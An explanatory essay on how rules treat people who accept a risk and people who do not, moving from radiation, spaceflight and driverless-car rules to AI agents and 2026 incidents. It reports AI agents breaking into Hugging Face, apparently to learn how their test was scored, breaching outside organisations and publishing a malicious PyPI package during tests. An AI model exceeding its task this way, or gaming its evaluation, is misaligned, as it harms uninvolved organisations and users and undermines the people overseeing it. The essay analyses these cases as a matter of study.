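In Great Britain, *The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* limit the radiation dose to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for an adult employee and 1 mSv for most members of the public. A millisievert measures a dose by the harm it is likely to do. Employers must keep every exposure below the limits and as low as they can, according to HSE's *Dose monitoring, assessment and recording*.

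Age accounts for part of this gap. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, estimates the harm from cancer at 5.5% per 1,000 mSv for the whole population and 4.1% for adults of working age. A worker who received 20 mSv every year from 18 to 65 would add about 3.9 percentage points to her risk. Someone who received 1 mSv every year for 80 years would add about 0.44 percentage points. Over a lifetime, the twentyfold gap becomes roughly ninefold. Some of the remaining gap probably exists because the public is larger than the workforce and harder to monitor, since nobody can give a dosimeter to everyone who lives near a hospital.

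The treatment of carers is better evidence that choice itself counts. A father who holds his child still during an X-ray may count as a "carer and comforter", someone who knowingly and willingly accepts radiation to help a patient, in which case the public limit doesn't apply to him. Another visitor exposed to radiation from a patient has a limit of 5 mSv over five years. The father's willingness and the good he does his child can explain why he may receive more, but pay and long-term monitoring can't, because he gets no wages for the exposure and isn't a radiation worker.

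Radiation limits during pregnancy are harder to interpret. An employee may receive 20 mSv a year, but once she tells her employer that she is pregnant, the employer must ensure that the foetus is unlikely to receive more than 1 mSv during the rest of the pregnancy. The limit may be stricter because the foetus, unlike its mother, did not choose the risk. But a foetus is also unusually sensitive to radiation, which would justify a low limit even if consent were irrelevant.

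### Spaceflight

American law on commercial spaceflight relies on consent much more openly. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, sets no maximum risk for paying passengers. The operator must describe the known hazards and the vehicle's safety record in writing, and warn passengers that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers may ask questions and must consent in writing before flying. In 2024 Congress extended a ban on most new passenger safety rules until 2028.

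People on the ground sign no consent to the risk of a launch, and the FAA protects them with numerical limits. Under the launch rule it adopted in 2020, no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of death or serious injury from a launch, and the expected number of these casualties across the whole public may not exceed one in 10,000. If a thousand people were each exactly at the individual limit, their combined expected casualties would be one in 1,000, ten times the collective limit, so the operator would have to move the flight path or clear some of them out of the area.

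The rule has an intermediate group, called neighbouring operations personnel, who do safety, security or other critical work at the launch site but have no part in the launch itself. Their individual limit is one in 100,000, ten times looser than everyone else's. They are told about the launch, which is not the same as consenting to the risk. The FAA also had a practical reason for the looser limit, since a site can't easily send its guards and safety staff home whenever another company is ready to launch a rocket.

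Besides respecting the passengers' choice, Congress wanted a young industry to grow, and nobody could yet say what safety standard a passenger rocket should meet. Passengers are also few, and they benefit from the flight. Even so, the difference in treatment would be hard to explain without consent, because a government that cared only about the number of deaths would have little reason to require passengers' signatures.

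| Rule | People who take part | Other people | What else could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE's boundary for tolerable risk of death | 1 in 1,000 a year for workers | 1 in 10,000 a year | Health, training, hours of exposure, numbers exposed |
| British radiation limits | 20 mSv a year for adult employees | 1 mSv a year | Age, years of exposure, monitoring, numbers exposed |
| US commercial spaceflight | Signed consent and no numerical limit for passengers | 1 in a million per launch for each person, and 1 in 10,000 expected casualties in total | Support for a new industry, few passengers, the benefit of the flight |

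### The German rule on sacrificing uninvolved people

In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. For unavoidable accidents, the ninth rule forbids choosing victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or offsetting one victim against another, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Under the same rule, parties who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

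Suppose a driverless taxi with two passengers loses its brakes. It can hit a wall or mount the pavement, where a man is waiting to cross. The German rule forbids it to save the passengers by driving into him. This is a prohibition, unlike the numerical limits for radiation or rockets.

It is hard to say who counts as uninvolved. The passengers who ordered a taxi may be travelling with a sleeping child who had no part in ordering it. Oncoming drivers also create traffic risks, as do cyclists to a small extent. EU drone law specifies how operators can make someone an involved person, whereas the German rule leaves programmers to decide who is involved.

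Another objection is that cars mostly shift small risks and rarely have to choose a victim. A car passing a lorry can move 20 centimetres further from it and closer to a cyclist. Suppose this cuts the passenger's chance of death from ten in a billion to four and raises the cyclist's from one in a billion to two. Nobody would call a single pass a sacrifice, but if cars do this ten billion times a year, they save 60 passengers and kill ten more cyclists. A rule that forbids sacrifices and permits shifts needs some account of when a shift becomes a sacrifice. Forbidding every shift would be worse, because a car could then hardly choose a position in its lane.

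The rule is also hard to reconcile with the permission to reduce the number of injuries. If the taxi were a minibus with eight people aboard, hitting the man on the pavement might save seven lives overall. The commission seems to let the number of injuries guide general programming as long as this doesn't shift harm onto anyone outside the risk. Someone who counts only deaths will reject that condition, but it will seem natural to someone who accepts the consent argument, because the passengers got the benefit of the ride and the man did not.

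People may refuse to buy cars that protect strangers over their own passengers. In experiments that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published in 2016, participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to ride in cars that protected the passengers. If the German rule kept buyers in ordinary cars, and those were more dangerous, it could cause more pedestrian deaths than it prevented. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires cars to put human life first and forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics, but it doesn't contain the rule about uninvolved people.

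### A tenfold rule for AI agents

An AI developer could copy the gap in HSE's limits. Suppose it lets an agent act without asking whenever the chance of a £50 loss to its user is at most 1%. The user might well accept that, because she chose the agent, can change its settings and keeps whatever it saves her. For a £50 loss to a bystander, the developer sets a limit ten times stricter, 0.1%. The factor of ten is only an example, since HSE's reasoning about factories doesn't make it the right number for software.

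If the agent takes 10,000 such actions a day, each exactly at the bystander limit, the expected number of losses is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a day, or 3,650 a year, totalling £182,500. An agent that took only 1,000 actions a day under the looser 1% limit would also cause an expected 10 losses a day, so the extra actions cancel the reduction in risk from the stricter limit.

A limit on the risk of each action therefore needs a limit on the total risk as well, as in the FAA's launch rule. If the developer will accept one expected loss to bystanders a day, an agent that takes 10,000 risky actions a day must keep the chance of a loss to one in 10,000 per action. Alternatively, it can keep the 0.1% limit, take only 1,000 risky actions a day, and ask its user before taking any more. The user can't consent for the bystanders, but might notice that an action is unnecessary.

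It also matters whether the same people are exposed each time. If the 10,000 actions each affect a different stranger, none of them has much to complain about beforehand. If they affect the same 10,000 people every day, each person has about a 31% chance of at least one loss within a year, assuming the risks are independent. Even the FAA's individual limit applies to each launch separately, so somebody exposed to a hundred launches a year at the maximum would run a one in 10,000 risk of death or serious injury.

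Software failures often aren't independent. All 10,000 actions may come from the same model, and a bad update could make them all go wrong together. If that happened one day in a thousand and nothing went wrong on the other days, the average would still be ten losses a day, but all 10,000 would come at once. HSE treats large accidents separately for a similar reason. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the chance of it is greater than one in 5,000 a year, however small the risk to each person. A developer could likewise release updates gradually, so that people notice a fault when it has reached a hundred bystanders rather than all of them.

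Showing that an action meets a stricter limit also takes more testing. To be 95% confident that an action goes wrong less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. For 0.1%, she needs about 3,000. The tests also have to check the effects on bystanders. If they check only whether the hotel's agent got cheap towels, even 3,000 trials won't show how it affected the clinic's booking page.

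It is unclear whose losses the total limit should count. If every company may cause one expected loss a day, a company can raise its allowance to ten by splitting into ten companies. A company could also fairly complain that it has the same allowance as a rival with a hundredth of its customers. And the harm may come from several companies at once, as when fifty hotels' agents overload one server. Each hotel sees only its own agent, and a developer sees only the agents that run on its own models, so in the clinic's case the company that rents out the server should probably enforce the total.

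## What developers' rules say about third parties, and who was harmed in 2025 and 2026

HSE's limits on deaths and the FAA's limits on launches are numbers that an inspector can check. OpenAI and Anthropic instead ask their models, in long documents, to use judgement about the people an action might affect.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The hotel case is one of these, because the manager's instruction about linen didn't address other people's websites.

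The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Both descriptions are broad enough to cover the linen supplier and the clinic's patients. The hotel's agent could have foreseen that thousands of queries an hour might slow a small supplier's website and anything else on the same server, though not that a clinic in particular would suffer.

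The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already included the aim of preventing serious harm to "users or others". Losing a £50 check-up may not count as serious, so the rules on side effects matter more to most of the patients.

A side effect is a result of an action that wasn't part of the task. The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes controlling and communicating side effects a "user-level" principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can explicitly override a user-level principle. This one used to be a "root-level" rule, which neither users nor developers can override. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change, but adds that, according to Anthropic's Claude Opus, it makes no practical difference, given what users could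 already do.

If the change does make a difference, the hotel, which gains from a fast agent, could now switch off the default that protects the patients by telling the agent to ignore its effects on other websites. OpenAI's root-level rules would still apply, but in the 2025 version these were mostly about catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command that ranks instructions. A slow booking page probably isn't any of these, unless the traffic is illegal. EU drone law is stricter, since an operator can't waive protection on behalf of the people below.

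OpenAI kept one rule about side effects at root level. A model must treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or a test. Without that rule, a model that mistook a real clinic for a test might act carelessly.

OpenAI's examples protect several kinds of outsider. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one example in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and customer service replies that only bereaved travellers are exempt. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. This protects the airline, a counterparty.

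In another example, a user wants an invitation for the birthday of Leo, a friend who has recently stopped drinking. ChatGPT suggests ramen and mini-golf and doesn't mention his sobriety. Leo isn't a counterparty, and he may never learn that ChatGPT had this information. His position is much like that of the brother whose messages a woman pasted into a chatbot, although here the model doesn't disclose what it was told.

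The answers in these examples would be the same whether or not the outsider had chosen to deal with ChatGPT. Only the user's permission matters in them, and no outsider approves anything. For instance, before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours, and it may not exceed them even if doing so would benefit the user.

None of the five values is about the consent of the people exposed. Human agency comes closest, because it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The cases that illustrate it concern users, such as someone about to send an angry email he may regret, though one could extend it to the patients, who had no chance to choose.

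OpenAI also sorts risks by source. As thezvi reports, its new list consists of manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Third parties appear on this list only as a possible source of risk, such as someone who hides malicious instructions in a web page. The hotel's flood of queries would count as a failure of the model. This classification helps engineers fix the agent, but it doesn't identify who would bear the harm.

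### Claude's constitution

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closer to separating counterparties from bystanders. In it, Anthropic calls other participants in a conversation "non-principals" and asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. This describes the linen supplier's position well.

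The constitution's guidance on avoiding harm covers people outside the conversation. Anthropic compares Claude to a building contractor who gives clients what they want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. The clinic's patients resemble the building's neighbours. The comparison doesn't imply that they should get more or less protection than the supplier.

When a request could lead to harm, Anthropic wants Claude to consider whether the risk falls only on people who have consented to it. For example, a user who asks how to fast for five days is mainly risking her own health, while one who wants to stop her elderly father from eating for five days is risking his. Other factors Claude is also meant to weigh include how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect and how directly Claude would cause it.

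The word "only" makes this factor fairly strict. If the supplier agreed to the extra queries but the patients did not, the risk would not fall only on people who had agreed to it. But this is one factor among several, and a large benefit or a very small risk could outweigh it. Anthropic doesn't specify how much more a risk should count when the people exposed haven't agreed to it, so the constitution has no equivalent of HSE's factor of ten.

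Two other parts of the constitution would help the patients. Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is instructed to do, and for harm it causes directly than for harm that happens through another person's free choice. The manager asked for a linen contract, but the agent came up with the queries itself, and they slowed the booking page without anyone else having to act.

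Neither company wants its models to go looking for strangers to help. Anthropic says Claude has a special responsibility not to cause harm, and distinguishes this from stepping in to prevent harm that nobody has asked Claude to deal with. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is not a goal for its models to pursue on their own. The patients therefore can't expect the agent to repair their booking page if somebody else breaks it, only to avoid breaking it itself.

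### From written rules to behaviour

Both documents are evidence of what the companies want, but much weaker evidence of what the models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The gap between a rule and a model's behavior can be large even when the rule is clear. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. OpenAI had published the first version of its Model Spec almost a year earlier and had revised it that February. The people affected were users, who could see the flattery and complain to OpenAI, but the clinic's patients would see a page that didn't load and complain to the clinic. A developer will therefore probably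 take longer to discover that its model is breaking a rule when only bystanders suffer.

thezvi complains that many examples in the new Model Spec have "overdetermined answers" and fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The airline example seems to have this problem. Inventing a death would be a lie and possibly fraud, and the user might get into trouble for it, so a model could reach the right answer without giving any weight to the airline's interests.

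A better test would vary only who is harmed. A researcher could run the hotel's task 1,000 times in a simulation where heavy queries slow only the supplier's catalogue, and 1,000 times in one where they slow only the clinic's page, with the same warning signs in both. If the agent slowed its queries in 600 of the supplier runs and 200 of the clinic runs, it would be protecting bystanders less than counterparties, regardless of its developer's written rules.

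### The people affected in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face was an involuntary risk-bearer because it had no part in the test. It had chosen to let strangers upload and download AI models and would have known that somebody might attack such a service, but that doesn't mean it accepted the risk. It was also a bystander, because the agents broke in rather than dealing with it.

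METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. The company therefore bore a risk for a purpose that had nothing to do with it.

Hugging Face's customers are harder to classify. A researcher who stores a model there has accepted some risk that criminals will break in, since no host can rule that out and she could have kept the model on her own computer. But she didn't choose to involve OpenAI, so she bore the risk from its test involuntarily.

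The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so for at least a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face could not have learned from OpenAI whom to hold responsible. Hugging Face contained the attack on its own, which a smaller company might not have managed.

Hugging Face's legal remedy is less certain. American law lets the victim of a computer break-in sue, but the relevant statute was aimed at people who intentionally enter a system without permission. OpenAI could argue that it never intended its agents to leave the test. A negligence claim wouldn't require proof of intent, but Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that the law allows recovery for the kind of loss it suffered. OpenAI later paused some of its training and tightened its controls,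 which protects possible future victims but doesn't compensate Hugging Face.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some of them as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The three organisations had not agreed to take part, so they were involuntary risk-bearers, like Hugging Face. The public learned of the earliest case at least three months after it happened. An organisation that knows about a breach can change its passwords and look for damage, so a delay of that length can itself cause harm.

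One of the models also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. People who install free software from strangers accept the risk that it contains mistakes, but not the risk that an AI company's test has put an attack in it. Like the maintainer who invites contributions from strangers, they bear this second risk involuntarily.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in a simulated environment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off. No real person could lose anything, so nobody had to consent, be warned or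 seek a remedy. The figures are evidence about how the models behave and can't be added to a count of people harmed.

If an agent did this outside a simulation, it might pressure an open-source maintainer to accept its harmful code. She would be a counterparty, because she would read its messages and could refuse. The pressure would still make it doubtful that she agreed freely, particularly if the agent threatened her reputation. Everyone who later installed the software would be a bystander. Her refusal would protect all of them, so wearing her down would remove a safeguard for thousands of people who have no contact with the agent.

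People who depend on a public service have even less choice. A patient registers herself for the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and in Clarkson's terms she may have invested some trust in it. But she has no rival public scheme to join if she dislikes the portal's security. If an AI agent got into her records or made the portal fail, she would be an involuntary risk-bearer even though she had signed up.

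Australian law would give her more than the hotel gives the clinic's patients. Organisations covered by the country's privacy law must notify people when a breach of their personal information is likely to cause them serious harm. She could also complain to the privacy regulator. Since June 2025 she has been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but only if it was intentional or reckless, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agent had simply gone beyond its task. None of this would help someone whose records stayed private but whose rebate arrived late because the portal was down.

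### Who was harmed in 9,001 incidents

Single cases don't show which groups are harmed most often. Allmendinger and colleagues' comparison of AI incidents with company filings comes closer to showing this, because it includes a label for who suffered each harm (an individual, a group of people, an organisation, society, or nature).

Two of Anthropic's models did most of the labelling from news articles and incident records, following a written codebook. The researchers compared the main model's labels with a person's on 100 incidents and found an agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The second model labelled a sample independently, and the two models agreed less on who was harmed (0.76 to 0.83, which is still respectable) than on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90). Victims are probably harder to label because a single event, such as a false news story about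 a politician, can harm both one person and the public.

Companies never disclosed the type of risk behind half of the 1,901 comparable incidents. They disclosed it both before and after the incident in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only beforehand in seven. Companies missed 41% of the incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society.

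Disclosure has improved, with the missed share falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But for harms to things like the news media and democratic processes, it was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since. The researchers say this is because someone who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, which costs the company money, while hardly anyone has a claim for damage to society as a whole.

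Companies may disclose a risk without describing it as a risk to other people. Of the 951 incidents whose type appeared in some filing, 365 matched passages that named only the company as harmed, for example through fines or lost revenue. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

The hotel would count as a user of AI, and companies had already disclosed the type of risk in only 24% of incidents involving systems they merely used, compared with 58% of those involving systems they provided to others. A company that buys an AI agent may know little about what could go wrong with it, or may consider the risks the seller's responsibility.

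These figures leave out about three-quarters of the 9,001 recorded incidents, because those involved no company that files with the American securities regulator. OpenAI doesn't file, but it was linked to more incidents than any company that does, except Google's parent, Alphabet. The databases also rely on news reports, so they miss harms that no journalist noticed. For example, they would probably not include a dozen cancelled check-ups in one town.

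None of the five labels shows whether the victims had chosen the risk. The student whom Gemini told to die and a pedestrian hit by a driverless car both count as individuals, but only the student had chosen to use the product. "Organisation" could mean the linen supplier or the clinic. "Society" is a better sign of involuntary exposure, because people can't opt out of living in one, but many of them also use the system that harms them.

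Neither "user" nor "bystander" fully describes the victim of a scam. Someone who sees a faked video advertisement on Facebook has chosen to use Facebook, but she hasn't chosen to let a criminal deceive her with AI. Calling her a user would suggest that she accepted the risk, and calling her a bystander would ignore that she was using the service. Companies missed 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, and the researchers note that the losses fall on the victims and rarely reach the platform.

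### Which groups experts consider most vulnerable

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran for three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The experts judged how likely and severe each risk was over the next five years, which groups were most vulnerable to it, and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

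They judged AI users and "affected stakeholders", which include the general public, to be the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, meaning that those who could reduce a risk have too little reason to do so because others would bear the loss. The warehouse company that saves $40,000 by going without a cut-off switch has the same kind of incentive.

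The experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. With practical safety measures, five risks were still above 10%. The researchers warn that these figures summarize what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. The experts also had to compare very different harms on one scale, so a small change in the scale's wording could move a risk across the 10% line.

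The results neither support nor refute a general claim that bystanders are more vulnerable than users, since both ended up at the top. Both groups also mix voluntary and involuntary risk-bearers. "User" includes someone who tries a chatbot for fun as well as a receptionist whose employer orders her to use a complaints tool. "Affected stakeholder" can include the linen supplier, which could have refused to deal, and a patient who could not. Vulnerability in this study means how exposed a group is to harm and how severe that harm could be, so a volunteer in a risky experiment can be far more vulnerable than an unwilling stranger who might lose 50p.

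### Coding whether exposure was voluntary

A study that measured voluntariness would have to label each combination of a person and a risk, rather than each incident, because one incident can harm several people who accepted different risks. If a car's driver-assistance system fails and the car hits a cyclist, the driver may have accepted some of the danger after reading the manual, but the cyclist accepted none of it.

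Coders would first record whether the person was a principal, a counterparty or a bystander. They would then answer a separate question about each of the five conditions for voluntary exposure, and record when she learned of the risk. The remedy available to her should have its own label, because getting compensation doesn't mean that she agreed to be harmed.

News reports will often leave these questions unanswered. An article about a driverless car may not make clear whether the injured passenger ordered the ride or was a child travelling with her mother. Coders should therefore be able to answer "unknown". If they had to guess, they might assume that passengers consented and pedestrians didn't, and the results would only reflect that assumption.

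Suppose that of 1,000 people, 200 are known to have been exposed voluntarily and 500 involuntarily, while the other 300 are unknown. The involuntary share is then between 50% and 80%. It would be about 71% (500 out of 700) if the unknown cases resembled the known ones, but there's little reason to expect that. People who chose to use a product often leave evidence, such as an account or a signed form, while bystanders leave much less, so the unknown cases may include a larger share of bystanders.

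To compare the groups' risks, the study would also need to estimate how many people were exposed without being harmed, because even a perfect count of victims doesn't give the rate of harm. If 500 of 5 million bystanders and 200 of 200,000 users are harmed, the rate is one in 10,000 for bystanders and one in 1,000 for users.

### A decision in the hotel case

The hotel's agent can't wait for such a study. Before it sends its queries, it needs to work out who might be exposed to risk, check which risks each of them has accepted, and decide whether to act, ask, warn or stop.

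The AI can identify the hotel and the linen supplier straight away because it has messages from both. It has no list of the other websites on the supplier's server and cannot know that one belongs to a clinic. But small businesses often rent shared servers, so it can infer that other websites may exist. It should therefore add "other people who rely on this server" to its list and assume that they have not accepted any risk.

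Next, the agent checks what each party has agreed to. If the hotel's software contains the instruction "all affected parties have consented to heavy traffic", the agent could reasonably believe this about the supplier, which the hotel has been in touch with, but it shouldn't believe it about strangers the hotel couldn't have found.

| Who may be exposed | What they have accepted | What the agent should do |
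|---|---|---|
| The hotel | A chance of overpaying | Act, and report the price |
| The linen supplier | Hard bargaining | Ask before sending heavy traffic |
| Unknown users of the server | Nothing, as far as the agent knows | Keep traffic too low for them to notice |
| The clinic's patients, once the agent knows about them | Nothing | Stop the heavy queries and tell the hotel, so that it can warn the clinic |

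In most cases, the agent can reduce the risk enough that it doesn't need to ask strangers for permission. Suppose the catalogue offers 20 fabrics in 30 quantities on 30 dates, or 18,000 combinations. Checking them all takes six hours at 3,000 queries an hour. Checking one in a hundred takes only 180 queries, which the agent can finish in 36 minutes at a slower rate of 300 an hour. It could also ask the supplier for a price list.

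A sample gives the agent less information, so suppose it raises the hotel's expected overpayment by £10. Running at full speed would cost the patients an expected £200 if they share the server, and nothing if they don't. Slowing down reduces the total expected loss if the chance that they share it is above 5% (£10 ÷ £200). The agent can't calculate that chance exactly, but 5% is a low threshold. Anyone who accepts the consent argument would slow down at an even lower chance, because the £10 would fall on the hotel, which wants the linen.

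Asking is useful when the person who answers would bear the risk. The supplier can agree to more queries on its own catalogue, but neither it nor the hotel's manager can agree on behalf of the clinic. The manager may still know something the agent doesn't, and a message such as "I can check every price tonight, but this may slow other websites" would at least let her choose the smaller sample.

Warning people is a fallback for risks that the agent can't remove but others can avoid. If the queries have already damaged the booking page, calling the clinic early would let its staff take confirmations by phone. The agent shouldn't treat a warning as permission to carry on, because some patients won't hear it in time.

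The developers' documents suggest slightly different defaults when the agent doesn't know who is exposed. Under OpenAI's, the agent should control foreseeable side effects and tell the hotel about them, though an explicit instruction from the hotel might change this. In one OpenAI example, an agent may pay a supplier's regular bills without asking if they are under $5,000, but Clubic reports that it must stop if the supplier's bank details change. A catalogue page that suddenly takes ten times as long to load is a comparable signal. The manager authorised a search for prices, but the slowdown gives the agent reason to think something has gone wrong.

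Anthropic's constitution suggests more caution with risks to unknown people, because not all of them have consented. It also advises Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it halfway, and to prefer reversible steps. A lost appointment may be hard to reverse, while a slow price search rarely does lasting damage.

Neither default can require an agent to stop whenever it can't classify everyone exposed to its actions, because then it could never open a web page. Stopping can also cause harm. If the clinic rings at half past five, the agent should end its queries at once, but it shouldn't abandon a supplier who is holding £40,000 of dyed cloth for an order due by six. It can place the order in one message, using the prices it already has.
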